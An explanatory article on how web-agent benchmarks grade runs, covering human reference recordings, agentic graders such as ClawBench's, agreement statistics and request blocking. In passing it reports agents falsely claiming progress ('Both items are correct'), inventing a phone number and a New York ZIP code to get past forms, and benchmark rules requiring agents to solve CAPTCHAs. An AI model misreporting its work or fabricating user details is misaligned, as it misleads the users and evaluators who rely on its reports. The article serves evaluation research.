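# Grading AI agents on web tasks: human references, agentic graders and step-level diagnosis

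## What it means to grade a web agent's run

A web agent is a program, built around a large language model, that carries out tasks on websites from instructions in ordinary language. A user might ask it to book a table or file a job application, and the agent clicks, types and scrolls through the site's pages much as a person would. Researchers compare web agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, each with a rule for deciding whether an attempt succeeded. An agent's success rate is the share of tasks it completes under those rules, so a bad rule can make the rate inaccurate. Developers also train agents on these verdicts of success or failure, and Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* that wrong verdicts corrupt training data as well as benchmarks.

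A run is one attempt at one task, from first action to last. Many papers call it a trajectory. The grader is whatever decides whether the run succeeded, and papers also call it a judge, verifier or evaluator.

### How a web agent works

The agent works in a loop. The browser supplies an observation of the current page, the language model chooses one action, the browser executes it, and the resulting page becomes the next observation. He, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *WebVoyager*, write the choice at step t as

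a_t = M(o_1, a_1, …, o_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t, I)

where M is the model, I the user's instruction, and the o's and a's are the observations and actions so far. The loop ends when the model issues a closing action or runs out of steps (15, in their experiments). In practice the model's memory is shorter than the formula suggests. Their agent kept its full history of thoughts and actions but only the three most recent views of the page.

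*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives agents observations as a screenshot, the page's HTML, or its accessibility tree, which is a compact list of the page's elements with their roles and text. Agents have a short list of actions: click, hover, type, press keys, scroll, manage tabs, and move between web addresses.

A run's trace is its stored record. Some benchmarks keep little more than screenshots and the agent's final answer. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of everyday tasks on live websites, keeps five layers: a video of the session, screenshots, the network traffic between browser and website, the agent's own messages, and its low-level browser actions. A screenshot shows what was on the page, the messages show what the agent took to be true, and the network traffic shows what the browser sent.

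### Why a simple order is hard to grade

One ClawBench task asks the agent to order a Big Mac and a 20-piece box of McNuggets on DoorDash, a food-delivery site, with the fastest delivery. Zhang and colleagues describe an attempt by Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, that took 161 actions and almost 13 minutes. The agent found a McDonald's, switched to the lunch and dinner menu, put the Big Mac in the cart, and added the nuggets after choosing three sauces. It then logged "Both items are correct." It reached the checkout page but did not finish selecting the fastest delivery or place the order. The browser's request to the server also lacked the required cart identifier.

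A grader that relied on the agent's messages would probably have passed this run. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) found in *An Illusion of Progress?* that agents' final answers often contain invented claims, which mislead graders into passing failed runs.

A form can also look complete but contain wrong details. A cart with the right two items looks much the same whether or not the customer has picked the fastest delivery. Xue and colleagues found that 57.7% of the errors made by Operator, OpenAI's web agent, involved filters or sorting options that it had set wrongly or left unset. Another of their categories covers omitted steps, such as not clicking "Submit" after filling in a form. In a ClawBench task on the website of the charity Make-A-Wish, the agent entered a phone number that appeared nowhere in the user's data, but the grader still passed the run.

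A customer can also do the task in many valid ways, such as adding the nuggets first or reaching the restaurant through a link instead of the search box, and still get the same meal. Even the contents of the order can vary a little. ClawBench's grader, which compares the agent's run with a recording of a person doing the same task, also faulted the DoorDash run for choosing one box of 20 nuggets instead of two boxes of 10. The instruction, as Zhang and colleagues quote it, was to order one 20-piece, so this reason looks wrong, although the verdict of failure was right.

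Finally, websites change. When a restaurant closes, a menu moves or a button is renamed, the stored description of a correct run goes out of date. Xue and colleagues examined 650 tasks from a benchmark about two years old and found that 47% were no longer valid or had outdated reference runs.

### Four ways of grading, in the order they arose

That older benchmark, *Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023), grades agents by matching their actions to recorded ones. Crowd workers demonstrated more than 2,000 tasks on 137 real websites. *Mind2Web* stores each demonstration as a sequence of pairs, each made up of an element of the page and an operation on it (click, type or select). The agent under test receives a saved copy of the page and the correct earlier steps, then predicts the next pair. Element accuracy measures how often it picks an acceptable element. Operation F1 measures the overlap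 between the predicted operation, including any typed text, and the recorded one. A step succeeds if both parts are right, and a task succeeds only if every step does. On new tasks from familiar websites, one of the paper's models got 52.0% of steps right but, under this strict rule, only 5.2% of tasks.

It is also unfair to agents that take another route, as Deng and colleagues acknowledged, since a saved page cannot respond to an action that the demonstrator never took. *ScribeAgent* (2024) gives two examples from its own tests on Mind2Web, both of which counted as errors. Its agent sometimes selected an element that did the same thing as the recorded one but sat deeper in the page's structure, and it clicked on a text box before typing where the recorded action was to type straight away.

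A month after Mind2Web, Zhou and colleagues checked the result of a run rather than the steps, so the agent could take any route. They built working copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a store-management system, and wrote checks for 812 tasks. If a task asks a question, a script compares the agent's answer with a reference answer. The two must be identical, or the answer must contain the reference, or GPT-4 must judge that they mean the same, so that "2h58min" matches "2:58". If a task changes something, the script inspects the site. For an instruction to post a question about needing a car in New York, it finds the latest post and checks that its address belongs to the "nyc" forum and its text contains "a car in NYC".

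Scripts of this kind are still used, and *WebChoreArena* (2025) adopts them for a later set of more tedious tasks. But they require a site whose internal state the researcher can read and reset, which excludes sites like DoorDash, whose order database outsiders cannot query. The scripts can also contain mistakes. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) tests its agents on WebArena-Verified, a later release with audited tasks and reference answers and fully deterministic checks, citing its greater reliability than the original.

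In January 2024, He and colleagues tested the agent on 15 live websites. Only 22.3% of their 643 tasks had a reference answer they considered complete and stable. People did the main grading. As a cheaper substitute, the researchers gave GPT-4V, a model that reads images, the task, the agent's answer and the screenshots from the run in one prompt, and asked whether the agent had succeeded. This method needs no script or server access, but the grader sees the agent's own answer and has to find the decisive detail among many screenshots in a single call. The protocol is still in use partly because new results must be comparable with old ones. *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-grained Evaluation* (2026) follows it, using the last 15 screenshots and a newer model as grader.

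Agentic graders, which came next, work in several steps and gather evidence before they give a verdict. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduced that name for them and tested a grader for programming on 55 software tasks with 365 requirements. The grader maps the project's files, locates the one that a requirement concerns, reads it, retrieves relevant passages from the run's log, and then decides whether the agent met the requirement. On runs by the coding agent OpenHands, the grader agreed with the human consensus on 65.03% of requirements when it had only the deciding component. Adding mapping, reading and locating raised agreement to 90.44%. Adding a memory of earlier verdicts made the grader worse, because one mistake led to others.

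*When AIs Judge AIs* (2025), a review, describes such a grader in general terms as an agent that can observe intermediate steps, use tools and reason over the log of actions. A grader can reopen a program's files after the run, but a checkout page is usually gone by then, so on web tasks the grader can search only what was recorded in the trace.

### Outcome scores and process scores

A grader can judge an agent's result or the work that led to it, and Rosset and colleagues treat the two separately. Their outcome score is a yes-or-no answer to whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. That still takes judgment, and they assume that users forgive a price of $5.95 rounded to $6 but not a warranty they didn't ask for.

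The process score is a number from 0 to 1 for how well the agent carried out the steps within its control. It rests on a rubric, a list of criteria for the task, each worth a number of points:

process score = points earned ÷ points available

with both sums running only over the criteria that apply. If the instruction names a substitute in case the nuggets are sold out, the criterion for the substitute counts only when they are. Suppose a rubric for the DoorDash order gives two points each for finding the restaurant, adding the Big Mac, adding the nuggets, choosing the fastest delivery and placing the order. The run described above earns six points out of ten, a process score of 0.6, and its outcome score is a failure.

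The process and outcome scores differ most when something on the website prevents the agent from finishing the task. An agent that finds the right product but reaches a login wall without a password gets full process credit, even though the user ends up with nothing. Rosset and colleagues treat sold-out goods and CAPTCHAs (tests meant to keep programs out) the same way. The agent loses process points for choosing the wrong product, inventing information or giving up after one attempt.

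### Measuring a grader against people

To test a grader, researchers have people label a set of runs and compare those labels with the grader's verdicts. In an invented example, people judged 30 of 100 runs successful.

| | People: success | People: failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: pass | 24 true positives | 14 false positives | 38 |
| Grader: fail | 6 false negatives | 56 true negatives | 62 |
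| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The grader and the people agree on 24 + 56 = 80 runs, or 80%. Precision is the share of the grader's passes that are real successes, 24 of 38, or 63%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed runs that the grader passes, 14 of 70, or 20%. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of successful runs that it fails, 6 of 30, or 20%. Precision depends on the agent as well as the grader. If the same grader, with the same error rates, scored a weaker agent that succeeded in 10 of 100 runs, it would pass 8 of the successes and 18 of the failures, and its precision would drop to 31%.

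Plain agreement can flatter a grader in a similar way. One that failed every run in the table without looking would agree with people 70% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, 0.80, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. If the two sets of verdicts were unrelated, a run would be marked "success" in both with probability 0.38 × 0.30 and "failure" in both with probability 0.62 × 0.70, so p_e is their sum, 0.548. Kappa is then 0.252 / 0.452, or about 0.56. For the grader that fails everything, p_o and p_e are both 0.70, so kappa is 0.

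This distortion appears in real tests. Zhuge and colleagues found that a simpler language-model judge matched the human consensus on 84.15% of requirements for MetaGPT, a coding agent that met about 22% of them. For OpenHands, which met about 43%, the judge's agreement fell to 60.38%. The judge was strict with both agents, which was usually correct for MetaGPT because it failed most requirements.

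### Human labels can be wrong

All these measures use human verdicts as the ground truth, but those verdicts contain errors too. In the study by Zhuge and colleagues, three experts spent 58 hours judging the coding agents' work, and pairs of them disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of the judgments. They then spent another 28.5 hours debating their way to a consensus. Measured against that consensus, one expert was wrong on 23.77% of the requirements for one agent, and a majority vote of the three reduced the error to 6.01%. Web benchmarks use similar safeguards. Xue and colleagues had at least two people label every run and a third settle conflicts.

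People also make mistakes on these tasks, which matters when a recording of a person serves as the standard. Zhou and colleagues asked five graduate students to try a sample of WebArena tasks, and the students completed 78.24% of them. Half of their failures came from misreading the request, such as giving a distance when asked for a time, or from leaving an answer or a form incomplete.

Agreement between people also varies from study to study. He et al. report a Fleiss's kappa of 0.7 among three annotators before discussion. In a set of 106 web runs, Rosset et al. found kappas between annotators of only 0.53 to 0.57 on outcome and 0.36 to 0.45 on process. After seeing the grader's verdict and scores, the annotators reversed 16.6% of their outcome labels, nearly always from success to failure. Rosset et al. take this to mean that the grader had found failures the annotators had missed, which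 is plausible because a wrong detail is easy to miss in a long run. Some annotators may also have deferred to a detailed explanation, and the reversals alone don't show how much each effect contributed.

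## How benchmark designers collect human reference outcomes

A grader needs some account of what counts as success, and in most benchmarks a person supplies it. People can write down the correct answer, list the steps or record a whole run before any agent tries the task, or they can judge what the agent did afterwards. References made beforehand can be reused for any number of agents, though they can go out of date. A verdict given afterwards fits the run it describes, but a person has to make a new one every time an agent runs.

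### Stored answers and stored steps

A reference outcome can be as small as a line of text. AssistantBench, a set of information-seeking tasks on the open web, stores one answer per task and scores an agent by how many words its answer shares with the stored one. Xue and colleagues point out that this works only when the answer stays the same over time, so the benchmark includes only such tasks. This excludes questions such as which flight is cheapest today. It also excludes instructions to book a flight, because the result is a reservation rather than an answer. Xue and colleagues also discuss Mind2Web-Live, which instead stores checkpoints, the specific web addresses or page elements that an agent has to reach. It covers only about 100 tasks, and its checkpoints break when a site changes.

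A human reference that lists each step contains more information. WebArena came with scripts that check results but no record of how a person would do each task. Shahnovsky and Dror (2026), in *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents*, supplied one by doing 794 of the 812 tasks themselves. For every step, they recorded the type of action and the name of the element they used. They left out the other 18 because they were not sure how to complete them, and they note that some WebArena tasks are unsolvable by design.

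They use these traces to measure how an agent works, while WebArena's scripts still decide whether it succeeded. Their main measure, averaged over tasks, is

step success rate = human steps that the agent matched ÷ human steps

A language model judges whether two steps mean the same thing. A second measure, the recovery rate, is the share of departures from the human path after which the agent returns to it. If the person looking for smartphones clicks "Products" and the agent clicks "About Us" and then "Products", this counts as one departure and one recovery.

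Shahnovsky and Dror compared two agents built on the same model. The first, which chooses one action at a time, matched 82% of the human steps. The second, which writes a complete plan first, matched 58%. Even on the tasks it completed successfully, the planning agent matched only 63% of the human steps and skipped or replaced the rest, so a grader that treated every missing human step as an error would often be wrong about this agent. The success figures need some caution, since the overall rates of 38% and 36% are higher than the rates listed for any single site.

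### From an everyday errand to a ClawBench task

ClawBench keeps a complete human run and, where possible, the data the person submitted at the end. Zhang and colleagues first had participants list websites they regularly use and propose realistic tasks that involve sending information to those sites.

Annotators then turned each proposal into a task card. The card lists the instruction, the starting URL, the files or personal details the task requires, the expected final state, and the network request that would make the result take effect. One instruction is to order a Pad Thai from Uber Eats to the user's home address, with the note "no peanuts".

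The user in every task in Zhang and colleagues' dataset is a fictional person, Alex Green. The dataset includes a profile with Green's address, work history, finances and preferences, and 32 of the 153 tasks come with an extra file, such as a grocery list or a pet's details. Each run also gets a new email address for registering accounts. Because people and agents work from the same profile, a grader can compare what they typed field by field.

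Next, the designers removed duplicates and tasks that only involve looking something up, because they wanted tasks that change something on a website. They also removed sites that were unavailable or restricted to certain countries, which left 153 tasks on 144 live sites.

Each of these tasks was then completed by one person in the same recording environment that the agents would use. According to the project documentation by Zhang and colleagues, the software starts a browser in an isolated container and prints a link. The person opens the link, does the task by hand in that browser, and closes the tab at the end.

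The recording of a human run has the same five layers as an agent's trace, but the layer for the agent's messages is empty. The recording therefore shows what the person did, such as picking one restaurant over another, but not why.

The median human run took 266 seconds, and nine in ten took 445 seconds or less. Agents were slower, with medians of 593 seconds for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 1,734 seconds for GLM-5, the latter close to the 30-minute limit. If the mean human run was about as long as the median, all 153 recordings took roughly 11 hours. That is fairly little time, and finding, writing and filtering the tasks probably took much longer.

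### Blocking the last request

An agent that completed one of these tasks would order a real meal or file a real job application. ClawBench prevents this by blocking the terminal request, the message the browser sends when the user presses a button such as "Place Order".

During the human run, the annotator finds this message and records a pattern for its web address, its method (usually POST, which sends data to a server), and the fields it must contain. For the odd-job service TaskRabbit, the pattern covers both the .com and .ca sites and matches messages that either create a job or confirm a booking.

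When an agent runs, a program connected to the browser's debugging interface checks each outgoing request. If a request matches the pattern, the program saves its contents, blocks the request, and ends the run. All other traffic goes through, including searches, logins and form checks, so the site behaves normally until the last click. The saved contents, called the payload, show exactly what the agent would have submitted.

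Zhang and colleagues tested the blocker on the human runs and report that it stopped the terminal request in 100% of them and never blocked ordinary navigation traffic. In an appendix, they say more narrowly that it stopped every annotated terminal request "that the reference reached". The 100% cannot mean that it stopped a request in all 153 tasks, at least with the current task files, because some tasks have no request that the blocker could catch. When a site demands payment and the test user has no valid card, the task file contains a placeholder pattern that never matches anything. In the Pad Thai order, which is one of these tasks, the agent is supposed to try the card it has, and the purchase presumably fails because the card is invalid.

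The agents' runs also produced fewer payloads than the design might suggest. Across eight models and 1,224 runs, the blocker fired 111 times, on 35 tasks. The eight published success rates add up to about 215 passes, so at least 104 passes, nearly half, came from runs without a captured payload. The grader had to judge those runs from the rest of the trace.

To check whether anything harmful had got through, Zhang and colleagues also sorted 177,687 other requests of types that can change data on a server. Advertising and tracking made up 57.1%, and 41.5% were security challenges or requests that only fetched data. Only 464 contained words like "submit", "checkout" or "payment", and inspection showed that none of those committed the user to anything.

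The method works only if the irreversible step happens in a single request. The designers therefore excluded tasks that change account settings in uncontrolled ways, take out paid subscriptions, or make several irreversible changes in a row. They also excluded sites that require a government ID or a code sent by phone. Users might well want an agent's help with any of these, but ClawBench does not test how well agents handle them.

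The blocker may also fire too early. In a task on the skincare shop Soko Glam, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had put a cleanser and a serum in the cart and was typing the street address when its run stopped. The blocker had fired on a preliminary request that the checkout page sent while the address was still empty. Zhang and colleagues write that the blocker ends a run as soon as it fires, so it may have stopped the agent before it could finish the form. They present the run as an example of an agent that fails to take the last step.

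### Verdicts on finished runs

Online-Mind2Web, built by Xue and colleagues, has 300 tasks on 136 live sites and stores no reference outcomes. They took 167 tasks from the original Mind2Web, rewrote another 24, adapted 34 from Mind2Web-Live and wrote 75 new ones. They left out ambiguous instructions, tasks that no longer worked, and sites with strong protection against bots. People did the tasks beforehand only to count the steps, which determines the difficulty. Tasks of up to five steps are easy, those of six to ten are medium, and longer ones are hard.

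After each run, annotators received the task description, the list of the agent's actions and the screenshots, and decided whether the agent had succeeded. Two people judged every run and a third resolved conflicts, so evaluating six agents on 300 tasks required at least 3,600 judgments.

Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence WebVoyager*, relied more on written rules. Two annotators first reviewed all 643 tasks of the original WebVoyager and found many that were ambiguous. "Book a highly rated hotel" might mean completing the reservation or just finding a suitable hotel. If a task said to search for the latest preprints on quantum computing, one annotator might accept a search, while another would expect the agent to present a paper.

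Akkil and colleagues' revised set has 535 tasks. Each task specifies the website to use, and an agent that finds the answer elsewhere fails. Each also has written criteria for success and failure, including acceptable variations of the answer and any interactions the agent must perform. Two researchers reviewed each task independently and agreed 95.9% of the time, but Akkil and colleagues do not explain how disagreements were resolved.

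The rules also let a person step in, but only to solve a CAPTCHA on a site that the task depends on. Researchers may repeat a run if something outside the agent caused the failure, such as a website outage, but not if the agent made a mistake or its own software crashed. Earlier evaluations had no common practice for such cases. Some counted every CAPTCHA as a failure, and others did not report what they did.

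Both groups measured success rates far below those that the agents' makers had reported on WebVoyager.

| Agent | Maker's figure, WebVoyager | People's verdicts, Online-Mind2Web | People's verdicts, Emergence WebVoyager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser Use | 89% | 30.0% | – |
| Agent-E | 73.2% | 28.0% | – |
| Operator | 87% | 61.3% | 68.6% |

Some of the agent makers' methods would have raised their figures. Browser Use's developers ran an automatic grader and then had people correct only the runs it had marked "failure" or "unknown". This could turn wrongly failed runs into successes but left wrongly passed runs uncorrected. They also removed 55 tasks as impossible, though Akkil and colleagues judge many of these to be merely difficult. The makers of Skyvern, another agent, changed a task that asked for a five-star recipe so that it asked for at least 4.5 stars. Akkil and colleagues could not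 establish how OpenAI had graded the runs of its agent, Operator, or which tasks it had removed.

Still, generous grading explains only part of the gap, because the Online-Mind2Web tasks are also harder. Xue and colleagues wrote a simple program that runs one Google search and opens one result. It solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks but only 22% of a sample of Online-Mind2Web tasks. They also told the agents not to use Google Search and stopped Browser Use and Agent-E after 25 steps.

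Operator's result on Emergence WebVoyager is a closer comparison, because that set was adapted from the original tasks. Akkil and colleagues removed easy tasks, which they put at about 15% of the original, and describe about 10% of the new set as more demanding. If Operator had passed every easy task in the original set, failed every demanding task in the new one, and done equally well on the rest of both, its rate would have dropped from 87% to about 76%, still well above the 68.6% it scored. Stricter rules, changes to the websites and more careful grading could all have contributed to the remaining difference, but the published figures don't show how much each contributed.

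Human judgments of agent runs are expensive to repeat. The OSU NLP Group's *Online-Mind2Web Leaderboard* now uses an outside company, Careerflow, to provide them. Kohli (2026) announced the arrangement in July 2026 in *Careerflow is now the official human evaluation partner for Online Mind2Web*. More than one trained reviewer judges each run, and a quality check then resolves disagreements. Careerflow's *Assessing the Real State of Web Agents* lists a price of $3,500 for a full set of 300 runs, or just under $12 a run, and $10 for each later run. The developers who submit an agent pay this fee, although Kohli describes the company as having no stake in the result.

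Scores have risen a great deal since Xue and colleagues tested Operator. The top two agents on Careerflow's page are Hark's Handoff, at 97.67%, and Yutori's Navigator n1.5, at 97.3%, a difference of one task out of 300. A single mistaken verdict could account for that gap, so reviewers' accuracy matters more than it did when most agents scored near 30%.

### References that go out of date

Dates are the simplest reason tasks expire. More than 75 of the original WebVoyager tasks contained fixed dates, such as those for a hotel stay in Bali from January 1 to 4, 2024. Researchers who later used the benchmark had to change these dates, and many did not report how. The choice of new date affects difficulty, because an agent may have to click through a calendar month by month to reach it. Akkil and colleagues replaced the dates with formulas, so the Bali stay always begins 20 days after the test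 and ends four days later. They also changed "open now" to "open at 10.00AM" in a search for locksmiths.

Formulas cannot help when a website removes a feature or starts to block bots. The dataset page for *Online-Mind2Web* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) has a dated log of the tasks its designers have had to change. They updated six in April 2025, 36 on November 3, 2025, and ten more by January 2, 2026. The updates from November to January affected 46 different tasks, or 15% of the benchmark, although the problems had probably built up over more than those two months. Three of the tasks updated in April needed updating again in November.

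The designers try to keep each replacement on the same website and at a similar length, and they add a date to its identifier so users can tell the versions apart. Even so, an agent tested in 2026 takes a partly different test from the one Operator took.

A verdict on a finished run stays valid even if nobody could repeat the task today, because the screenshots still show what the agent did. A stored answer or human run goes out of date more easily, because researchers compare it with later runs. Zhang and colleagues accept that nobody can reproduce their runs exactly, and publish the traces so that others can check each verdict against what the site showed at the time. The human traces for WebArena should stay useful longer, because its sites are copies that researchers control.

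Websites can also vary by country, so a human run recorded in one country may not match what an agent sees in another. Akkil and colleagues note that ESPN may show or hide whole sports on its home page depending on the visitor's country, and that sites in the European Union may add a cookie notice. They recommend running every test from a US IP address.

### Can one person's run stand for every acceptable outcome?

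Many instructions leave some choices to the agent. In the Soko Glam task, the agent can choose any cleanser and any serum from a certain collection. In a ClawBench task on the property site Zillow, it can choose any one-bedroom apartment in downtown Toronto under a price limit. The person who recorded the reference had to pick specific items, and the recording does not show which details were that person's choice and which the user required.

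Zhang and colleagues intend the human run to define the final state and the contents of particular fields, while the agent may take another route to an equivalent result. For the Pad Thai order, they list four conditions: the agent must reach the final checkout step, the cart must hold exactly one Pad Thai, the address must be the user's home, and the order must include the note about peanuts. The agent may choose the restaurant. The specific requirements all come from the instruction and the user's profile. The human run adds evidence that a person could complete the task at the time, and shows how far the checkout went. In the DoorDash case, by contrast, the grader treated the form in which the person had ordered the nuggets as a requirement.

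Another difficulty arises when a task needs details that the profile lacks. One task asks for car insurance quotes from Insurify, which serves only the United States, but Alex Green lives in Toronto. When the site rejected the Canadian postal code, the agent, Qwen 3.5, entered a New York ZIP code, and the grader passed the run. Passing it seems sensible if the aim is to see quotes. However, the agents had instructions to stop and explain if a task required information that they could neither find nor reasonably infer, so a stricter grader could have failed the run for inventing an address. A recording of one person getting past the same form cannot show which grade is right.

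With only one recording per task, a person's mistake, such as misreading the request, can also end up in the reference. A second and third recording of every ClawBench task would take about 23 more hours by the estimate above, and would expose some of these mistakes and show which details vary from person to person.

The second version of ClawBench, which has 130 tasks on 63 platforms, no longer uses a human run in scoring. Contributors still test each new task by hand before they submit it. According to Zhang and colleagues, a program first checks whether the agent's final request matches the expected pattern, and a language model then compares the payload with the instruction. In the May 2026 results, the leading agent sent a matching request on 63 tasks, but the model accepted the submitted data on only 24. Sending a matching request is thus weak evidence that an agent has filled in the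 form correctly.

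## Graders that compare the agent's run with a human's run

In the first version of ClawBench, the grader scores each agent run by comparing it with a recording of a person doing the same task. The grader is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a fixed set of rules. Claude Code can open and search files, so it can find evidence in the logs and screenshots instead of receiving everything in one prompt.

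The grader receives the instruction, the task card, the human run, the agent's trace and any data that the request blocker captured. Zhang and colleagues write its verdict on task t as

Score(t) = A(q, T_agent, T_human)

where A is the grader, q the instruction, and T_agent and T_human the two recordings. The score is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and an agent's success rate is its average score over all tasks. An agent that fills in nine of ten fields correctly therefore scores the same as one that never opens the website. The designers accept this because partial progress is rarely any use to someone whose order never went through.

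The grader pairs up corresponding steps in the two runs, notes where they diverge, checks the required fields, and decides whether the agent reached an equivalent end. It then writes a justification, which can be more informative than the verdict. In the Make-A-Wish run, for example, the grader passed the agent but mentioned the invented phone number in its justification. Some runs have no justification, so for a task on the scheduling site Doodle, Zhang and colleagues had to read the outcomes from the blocker's record.

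The grader, Sonnet 4.6, was also the highest-scoring agent in the paper, so it graded its own runs. The designers acknowledge this overlap and compared the grader's judgments with people's separately for different models.

### The pass and fail rules

The grader's prompt contains 12 rules. The first is to pass the run if the agent completed the task and fail it otherwise. The rest mostly cover cases where the benchmark or the website stops the agent from finishing.

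If the blocker stops a run, the run passes as long as everything the agent did before that was correct. The agent does not have to reach a confirmation page, because the site never received the order. On tasks that require payment, the agent has a fake credit card and must enter its details and press the payment button to pass, even though the payment will fail. An agent told to "proceed to checkout" must also try to fill in the form and click the button.

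Agents must use the email address they are given whenever a site requires an account or a code. They have no phone that can receive codes, so an agent passes if it completes every step before a phone check. If a CAPTCHA appears, the agent must try to solve it and fails if it cannot.

The last two rules treat similar obstacles in opposite ways. In both cases, the user doesn't get what they asked for, and Rosset and colleagues' scheme could give both runs full credit for process while failing them on outcome. ClawBench passes one run and fails the other, so its single verdict sometimes measures the result and sometimes the agent's effort.

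One reason for the difference is that no agent can pass a phone check without a phone, whereas Zhang and colleagues have seen models solve some CAPTCHAs. They also note that a CAPTCHA failure can reflect the browser software or the site's defences as well as the model. The rule affects the scores, since eight of the 26 Sonnet 4.6 failures they inspected involved an anti-bot barrier. It also fits poorly with the paper's statement of intended use, which says the benchmark's materials must not be used to bypass anti-bot systems. An agent that declined to solve a CAPTCHA for that reason would fail.

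Another rule lets an agent pass without submitting a form if the form requires a phone number and the agent "understood that". The grader has to infer this understanding mainly from the agent's messages, where agents also make false claims about their progress.

### Tuning the rules on labelled runs

The designers adjusted these rules with a calibration loop. It starts with a first draft of the prompt and a set of runs that people have already marked as passes or failures. Zhang and colleagues describe the following steps:

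1. Grade every run in the set with the current prompt.
2. Collect the runs on which the grader and the people disagree. If they make up no more than a chosen share of the set, stop and keep the prompt.
3. Otherwise, take the disagreements one at a time. Work out why the grader went wrong, edit a rule and grade that run again, until the verdict matches the human one.
4. Go back to step 1 with the edited prompt, which will show whether the edits have spoiled any verdicts that were right before.

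The loop also stops after a maximum number of rounds. In that case it returns the latest prompt without another full test, so nobody knows whether the last edits broke anything.

A loop like this can overfit, so that the rules match the labelled runs better than they match new ones. Suppose the grader's verdicts at first differ from the human labels on 10 of 50 runs, and after two rounds of edits they differ on one. Agreement on those runs has risen from 80% to 98%, but it may have risen much less on new runs, because the designers edited the rules until these particular verdicts changed.

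The loop also treats every human label as correct. If an annotator missed a wrong delivery date and passed the run, step 3 would keep editing the rules until the grader passed the run too.

The final prompt shows some signs of overfitting. Three of its 12 rules cover payment, three cover the blocker and two cover phone numbers, with a good deal of repetition, as you would expect if someone had patched the prompt after each disagreement. But a dozen short rules can't encode the details of many individual runs, and none of them names a website or a task. Most would probably help with new runs too.

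Testing the grader's prompt for overfitting requires labelled runs that were not used to edit it. Zhang and colleagues call their calibration set "held-out", but they edited the prompt to fit that set, so it cannot be used for this test. Their description of the editing loop does not include the size of the set, the number of rounds or the threshold for stopping. They report separately that the grader agreed with people on 93.46% of Sonnet 4.6's runs, which would be good evidence against overfitting if those runs were not in the calibration set.

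### The half-filled form at Soko Glam

Zhang and colleagues use the Soko Glam run to argue for comparing the agent's run with a person's. The blocker fired on a request that the checkout page sent before the agent had filled in the form. The request's street address, city and phone number fields were all empty. A grader that checked only for a matching request would have counted the purchase as complete. ClawBench's grader failed the run because the agent never reached the "Continue to shipping" button that the person had clicked.

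The example shows that a matching request is not enough. It doesn't show that a grader needs a human run, because anyone who read the captured data would have noticed that the order had no address.

The verdict is also hard to reconcile with the grader's own rules, under which a run stopped by the blocker should pass if all earlier inputs were correct. The published trace shows no wrong input, and the blocker probably stopped the run. The run lasted only 173 seconds, so it reached neither of ClawBench's time limits, which are five minutes without an action and 30 minutes in total. The software may instead have crashed, or the agent may have quit, though it would be odd to quit halfway through typing an address. If the blocker ended the run, we can learn little about the agent from the failure, and the designers should correct the pattern and repeat the test.

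### Matching the person's steps or the person's result

The grader matches the agent's steps to the person's, but an agent can succeed while skipping or replacing many of the person's steps, as Shahnovsky and Dror's planning agent did. However, most of the recording would be of little use to a grader that ignored the steps.

None of the 12 rules mentions the human run, so the grader has to decide which differences between the runs matter. In its published justifications, it mostly compares where the two runs ended. On the car-sales site AutoTrader, for example, it failed an agent that had filled in part of a listing but "never reached the same final submission point as the human". This is a sensible use of the recording, because an instruction to post a listing does not specify which button completes the task on that site.

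The DoorDash comparison is unclear because the instruction quoted in the paper differs from the one in the published task list. The grader's objection to a single box of 20 nuggets looks wrong under the quoted instruction, but the task list specifies two 10-piece boxes. If the agent received that version, the person had followed the instruction and the grader was right to object.

A short list of requirements for each task, like the four conditions Zhang and colleagues give for the Pad Thai order, would reduce this confusion. The grader could then tell which of the person's choices the user had required.

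### Passes without a captured request

As calculated earlier, at least 104 of the roughly 215 passes in the paper came from runs with no captured request. The total is the sum of each model's passes, calculated from its success rate on the 153 tasks.

| Model | Success rate | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 51 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 26.1% | 40 |
| GLM-5 | 24.2% | 37 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.0% | 29 |
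| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.3% | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.8% | 15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5% | 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 3.3% | 5 |
| All eight | 17.6% | 215 |

The total agrees with the average share of models that solve a task, which Zhang and colleagues give as 0.176. The minimum of 104 assumes that all 111 runs with a captured request passed, but one of them, the Soko Glam run, failed, so the minimum rises to 105.

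Of the 153 tasks, 68 were not solved by any model, so at least one model solved each of the other 85. The captured requests came from only 35 tasks, so on at least 50 tasks some agent passed even though the blocker captured no request from any of the eight agents.

This weakens the idea that ClawBench checks its results against what the agent tried to submit. It is very important to know how accurate the grader is on runs without a captured submission, and a single agreement figure for all runs would not show that.

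The calculation does not show that these passes were wrong. Some tasks have no request for the blocker to catch because the fake card cannot pay, and others end at a phone check. An instruction may ask the agent only to reach a payment page. The traces still contain ordinary network traffic, which may show what the agent entered. Someone would have to sort the passes by task and check the traces to count how many fall into each group and how many are mistakes.

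### Scoring without the human run

On May 9, 2026, Zhang and colleagues added the two-stage scoring that they now use for the second version of ClawBench, in which a program checks the final request and a language model then checks the submitted data. A run passes only if it succeeds at both stages:

Reward = Intercepted AND Match

The default model is DeepSeek V4 Pro. Zhang and colleagues explain on the public leaderboard that an agent should fail at the second stage if it places an Uber Eats order to the wrong address, even though it sent the right kind of request.

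This method is easier to run and repeat. Nobody has to record a person doing the task, the first stage always gives the same answer for the same request, and the score is available soon after the run. Other researchers can download the traces and grade them again. Zhang and colleagues report that when the same model graded two independent runs of the same agent, the scores were within two percentage points of each other, or two to three tasks out of 130.

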